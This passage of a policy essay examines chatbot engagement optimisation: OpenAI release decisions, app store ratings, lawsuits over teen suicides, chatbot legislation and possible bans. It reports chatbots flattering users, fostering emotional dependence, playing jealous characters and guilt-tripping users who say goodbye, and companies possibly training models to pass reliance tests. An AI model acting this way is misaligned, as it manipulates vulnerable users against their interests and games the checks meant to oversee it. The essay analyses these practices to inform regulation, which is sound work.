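The company would be strongly tempted to release it. A version like this would have supplied more than half of the 5% increase in daily users that OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo set as a goal. The company should first check that the failure is real. A three-point fall could easily be due to chance in a test of 200 replies, but almost certainly not in a test of 1,000.

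If the failure is real, the company should hold the release, train the new version not to give replies that build dependence, and repeat the A/B test. If the repaired version still raises daily users by 2.5%, the company can release it and has lost very little. If the gain disappears, it probably came from making people dependent, and the company will have evidence of this that no outside researcher has yet been able to produce.

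In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an updated GPT-5.6 Sol model. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the update did about as well as its predecessor in simulated conversations about emotional reliance, but significantly worse in those about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway because undesirable replies had not increased when real users tried it. The company promised to investigate why the two tests gave different results.

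OpenAI had a better reason here than it did for the flattering update of April 2025, because it was weighing one safety result against another rather than against usage. But tests on real users can easily miss a rare harm. If a dangerous reply occurs ten times in a million conversations, a 30% increase makes it 13, which nobody could distinguish from chance. To guard against this, a company could decide before seeing any results how large an online test must be to overrule a failed simulation.

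OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the first GPT-6 model OpenAI released, beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including sexual content and emotional reliance. Figures in circulation suggest that GPT-6 did worse than an earlier model at handling sexual content with users under 18, scoring 0.904 against 0.984. If correct, they mean it failed six times as often on difficult prompts. These figures can't describe Astra, but they may describe one of the two models covered by OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a separate safety report from October.

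Astra's better scores don't contradict the poor rating for ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI ran the tests with its under-18 protections switched on, so they don't measure what happens when ChatGPT mistakes a 13-year-old for an adult. They also compare one model with another, so a better score doesn't show that a model is good enough. OpenAI writes the policies, picks the conversations and decides what to do about a failure. The test would be harder to ignore if an outside body set the minimum score.

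### What app stores can do

Apple and Google can set an age rating for an app, demand changes, or remove it. They have little money at stake in companion apps. If the stores took 30% of the $150 million these apps earned in the first quarter of 2026, they would have made $45 million between them.

App stores base age ratings largely on what developers report. Apple listed Grok as suitable for 12-year-olds when xAI added Ani, a flirtatious companion, in July 2025. That month Apple introduced new ratings of 13+, 16+ and 18+ and told developers to consider chatbots when reporting sensitive content. But the ratings cover content, not how hard an app makes it to leave, so a companion that pressures users to stay could still get a low rating if it avoids swearing and nudity.

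The stores' content rules have a similar gap. Apple bans overtly sexual and pornographic material, and Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. In January 2026 three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked both companies to remove Grok and X over the sexualised images of real people. Both apps stayed in the stores while X restricted the image tool in stages. Removal would have stopped new installations, but existing users could have kept the apps, and anyone could still have used the websites.

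App stores could do more about engagement by banning specific tactics, such as notifications in which a character complains of being abandoned. They already review apps before listing them, and a ban would apply to foreign developers as well as American ones. Reviewers would struggle to test how a character behaves after three months of use, but they could find daily rewards, streaks and guilt-inducing exit screens in an afternoon.

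### The chatbot lawsuits

Two cases brought by bereaved parents have shaped the legal argument about engagement. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that Character Technologies had deliberately made its characters seem human and used manipulative and sexual design to keep children talking.

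In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than about the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As a result, no jury decided whether Character.AI had pursued engagement at children's expense or whether this had caused Sewell's death.

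Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through memory, simulated empathy and constant agreement. They later alleged that OpenAI had tried to increase engagement by dropping a rule against discussing suicide and instructing the model to stay in such conversations. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

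The claim about the changed rule is the most specific, but even if OpenAI changed the rule, it may not have done so to increase engagement. A chatbot that abruptly refuses to talk to a suicidal teenager might leave him more alone, so OpenAI could have had a clinical reason for the change. Internal documents from the time of the decision would help settle this, particularly if they mentioned usage.

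States have also sued. Kentucky alleged in January 2026 that Character.AI uses addictive design to hook minors. Florida's case against OpenAI and Pennsylvania's against Character.AI instead concern medical claims, such as a character's claim to be a psychiatrist.

Two verdicts against social-media companies in 2026 have encouraged suits against chatbot companies. JCOTS reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design, and that a New Mexico case ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety. Neither verdict binds courts hearing chatbot cases, but the California one shows that a jury can hold a company liable for its product's design without blaming it for what users posted. Chatbot companies may find this argument harder to rebut than social networks did, because their own models write the replies.

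Chatbot cases may be harder to win than cases about social media feeds in another respect. Feeds give everyone much the same scrolling and autoplay, while each chatbot conversation is different, and the person who died may have been ill before the conversations began. A family only has to show that the design probably contributed to one person's harm, not that it harms people on average. But they still need evidence about that person, and a chat log is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than of how it affected them.

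The New Mexico case may be the more useful model because it depended on whether Meta had misled people. OpenAI has promised that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If internal records showed otherwise, a state could sue over the false promise without proving that anyone had become dependent. The risk of such a suit gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less.

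Damages alone may not change much, because Meta takes in more than $375 million on an average day. But lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, and a company that knows a court may read its messages has some reason to hesitate before choosing a model that its own testers distrust.

### Duties in law so far

Lawmakers introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 American states had passed at least one by the end of July. Congress had passed none. The table lists the main duties related to engagement or dependence. It shows the status of the federal bills as of August 2026, according to JCOTS.

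| Measure | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts | In force since November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | Have a protocol to prevent content about suicide; for known minors, block sexual material and suggest a break every three hours | In force since January 2026 |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Keep minors off AI companions and verify users' ages | Introduced |
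| SAFE BOTs Act (federal) | Suggest a break to minors after three hours; states could not legislate on the same matters | Introduced |
| KIDS Act (federal) | Suggest a break to minors after three hours and give them crisis information | Passed by the House |
| CHATBOT Act (federal) | Do not advertise a chatbot as a licensed professional | Introduced |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Answer questions about safety testing and effects on minors | Opened September 2025 |
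| European Commission investigation of Grok on X | Assess and reduce serious risks | Opened January 2026 |

The federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

A reminder after three hours would rarely affect the heaviest users. Character.AI's users spent an average of an hour and a half a day on it in 2024, so a typical user would never see one. Someone who spends three hours in a single conversation may already be too absorbed to care. Regular reminders that a chatbot is not human, which many of the state laws require, probably do even less to reduce attachment, because people respond socially even to chatbots they know are software.

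The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. An inquiry like this could be valuable because the agency can demand the internal data on usage and harm that researchers lack, but it sets no rules for how chatbots behave.

The European investigation concerns sexualised images, not dependence, but the Digital Services Act, under which it was opened, also requires the largest platforms to deal with serious risks to users' wellbeing. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. For a company of Meta's size, the maximum fine would be more than 30 times the New Mexico verdict. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation of X the same month.

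Virginia considered two bills in 2026 and sent both for study. The Senate bill would have required large chatbot operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk to them, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation per day. It was unusual in making companies responsible for dependence itself. But companies would have had to monitor users' conversations to comply, and the state would have had to prove that a company should have noticed a user becoming dependent.

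In August, JCOTS recommended bringing legislation back with a focus on design features, not content. Its proposals, which are not yet a bill, would apply to general assistants as well as companion apps. They include:

- a break reminder every two hours for adults as well as minors
- a summary of use at the end of each session
- no manipulative design that makes leaving a chat or deleting an account harder than staying
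- a default version with little flattery, no romance and no human-like manner, though adults with an account could choose another

The rule about leaving is the most promising because it applies when a user has already made a decision, but its wording would matter. A chatbot that says "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" hasn't disabled the exit button, so a company could argue that leaving was no harder than before. The rule about defaults is harder to describe as a rule about design alone, because a chatbot expresses flattery and romance in words.

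JCOTS also suggests exempting chatbots that limit continuous use to three hours, or that don't carry memories from one conversation to the next. This would change the incentive more directly than a reminder would, because a company could avoid the law's other duties by giving up a feature that may keep people attached. However, Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to check that companies comply.

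### Whether a law could ban engagement optimisation

Legislators could try to ban designing chatbots to increase engagement, instead of addressing the effects. California came close in an early draft of SB 243, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill.

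Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The harm requirement excludes most of what companion apps do. A message that delays a goodbye by 82 seconds may be manipulative, but a regulator would have trouble showing significant harm. A regulator would have a much stronger case against a character that talked a user out of seeing a doctor.

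A wider ban would need to define engagement optimisation, which is hard because it depends on a company's motive, and companies could truthfully give other reasons for nearly every change. A law could avoid the question of motive by forbidding certain training signals or features, or by limiting users' measured reliance on chatbots, though each approach would cover different cases.

| Practice | Ban on usage data in training | Ban on listed features | Limit on measured reliance |
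|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's reward for replies that users answer | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on the result |
| Meta's reward for heart reactions | Allowed, since hearts measure approval | Allowed | Depends on the result |
| OpenAI's choice of a flattering update by A/B test | Allowed, unless the ban covers selection | Forbidden only if the list includes flattery | Depends on the result |
| xAI's instructions for a jealous character | Allowed | Forbidden if the list includes jealousy | Depends on the result |
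| Faster replies that bring people back | Allowed, unless the ban covers selection | Allowed | Allowed |

A ban on usage data in training would be fairly easy to audit, since auditors could check the code and data to see which signals a company used. But it wouldn't stop companies from using A/B tests to choose which model to release, which can have much the same effect. If the ban covered that choice as well, a company couldn't use return visits to choose between a slow model and a fast one, and users would lose improvements they wanted.

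Regulators could check for listed features without access to a company's records. If an app answered one goodbye in a hundred with a guilt trip, a regulator who sent 200 scripted goodbyes would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. But companies can replace a banned tactic with a legal one, and would tend to do so automatically if they kept choosing models by how much people use them.

A legal limit on users' measured reliance on a chatbot would cover any tactic, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It would also be the hardest rule to enforce, because researchers haven't agreed how much reliance is too much, and companies would train their models to pass whichever test the law specified. For now, the most workable approach may be to ban a short list of tactics, such as pleading with users who say goodbye, and require companies to run reliance tests and publish the results. Lawmakers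 could then use those results to decide whether a stricter rule is justified.

### Free speech, adult choice and rivals who do not comply

In the United States, a company could argue that its chatbot's replies are speech, which the First Amendment protects from most government control. JCOTS notes that users may also have a right to receive such replies, and that it is too early to know whether anyone will challenge the state laws on these grounds. The objection to a rule against flattery, which regulates opinions, is much stronger than the objection to a limit on notifications or streaks, which regulates how a product operates whatever its characters talk about. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting addictive social-media feeds for minors, which suggests that rules about design can survive. The ruling does not settle the matter for chatbots,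 because their design and speech are much harder to separate.

One objection is that adults are entitled to products that others think are bad for them. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI quotes its internal slogan, "Treat our adult users like adults", by which it means allowing as much freedom as possible without causing harm. Virginia's proposed defaults partly meet this objection, because an adult who wanted a flirtatious or flattering chatbot could still choose one. The defaults would mainly help people who never asked for such a chatbot and wouldn't have noticed what it was doing.

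But defaults would do little for a lonely person who switches on the romantic version and then can't stop using it. They also reduce privacy, because if adults need an account to have romantic conversations, the company will hold a list of people who wanted them. The case for overriding an adult's choice is strongest when the user couldn't have known what they were choosing, as with xAI's hidden instructions, or when the tactic works against a user's decision to leave.

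Companies also object that if they comply, users will move to rivals that don't. Some certainly would, but the effect on harm depends on how many. Suppose a law stops all the extra harm from products that obey it, and a share *m* of their users move to products *k* times as harmful as the originals were. Total harm falls if *m* × *k* is less than 1. If the rivals are three times as harmful, the law reduces harm as long as fewer than a third of users leave. Probably few people would leave ChatGPT because it stopped flattering them, but a companion app's most attached users might well move to a rival whose characters beg them to stay.

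Governments have some power over companies abroad. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and app stores can remove an app even if its maker has no office in the country. Governments can do very little about models that people download and run on their own computers, though the effort involved will deter most users.

In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026), OpenAI called for shared international standards and an institute to develop them. Common rules would put a careful company at less of a disadvantage, since its rivals would have to comply too. They could also favor OpenAI, which can afford age-prediction systems and large safety teams that a small competitor can't. Governments could reduce that advantage by exempting chatbots that leave out the risky features, since a small company could then comply without those systems and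 teams.
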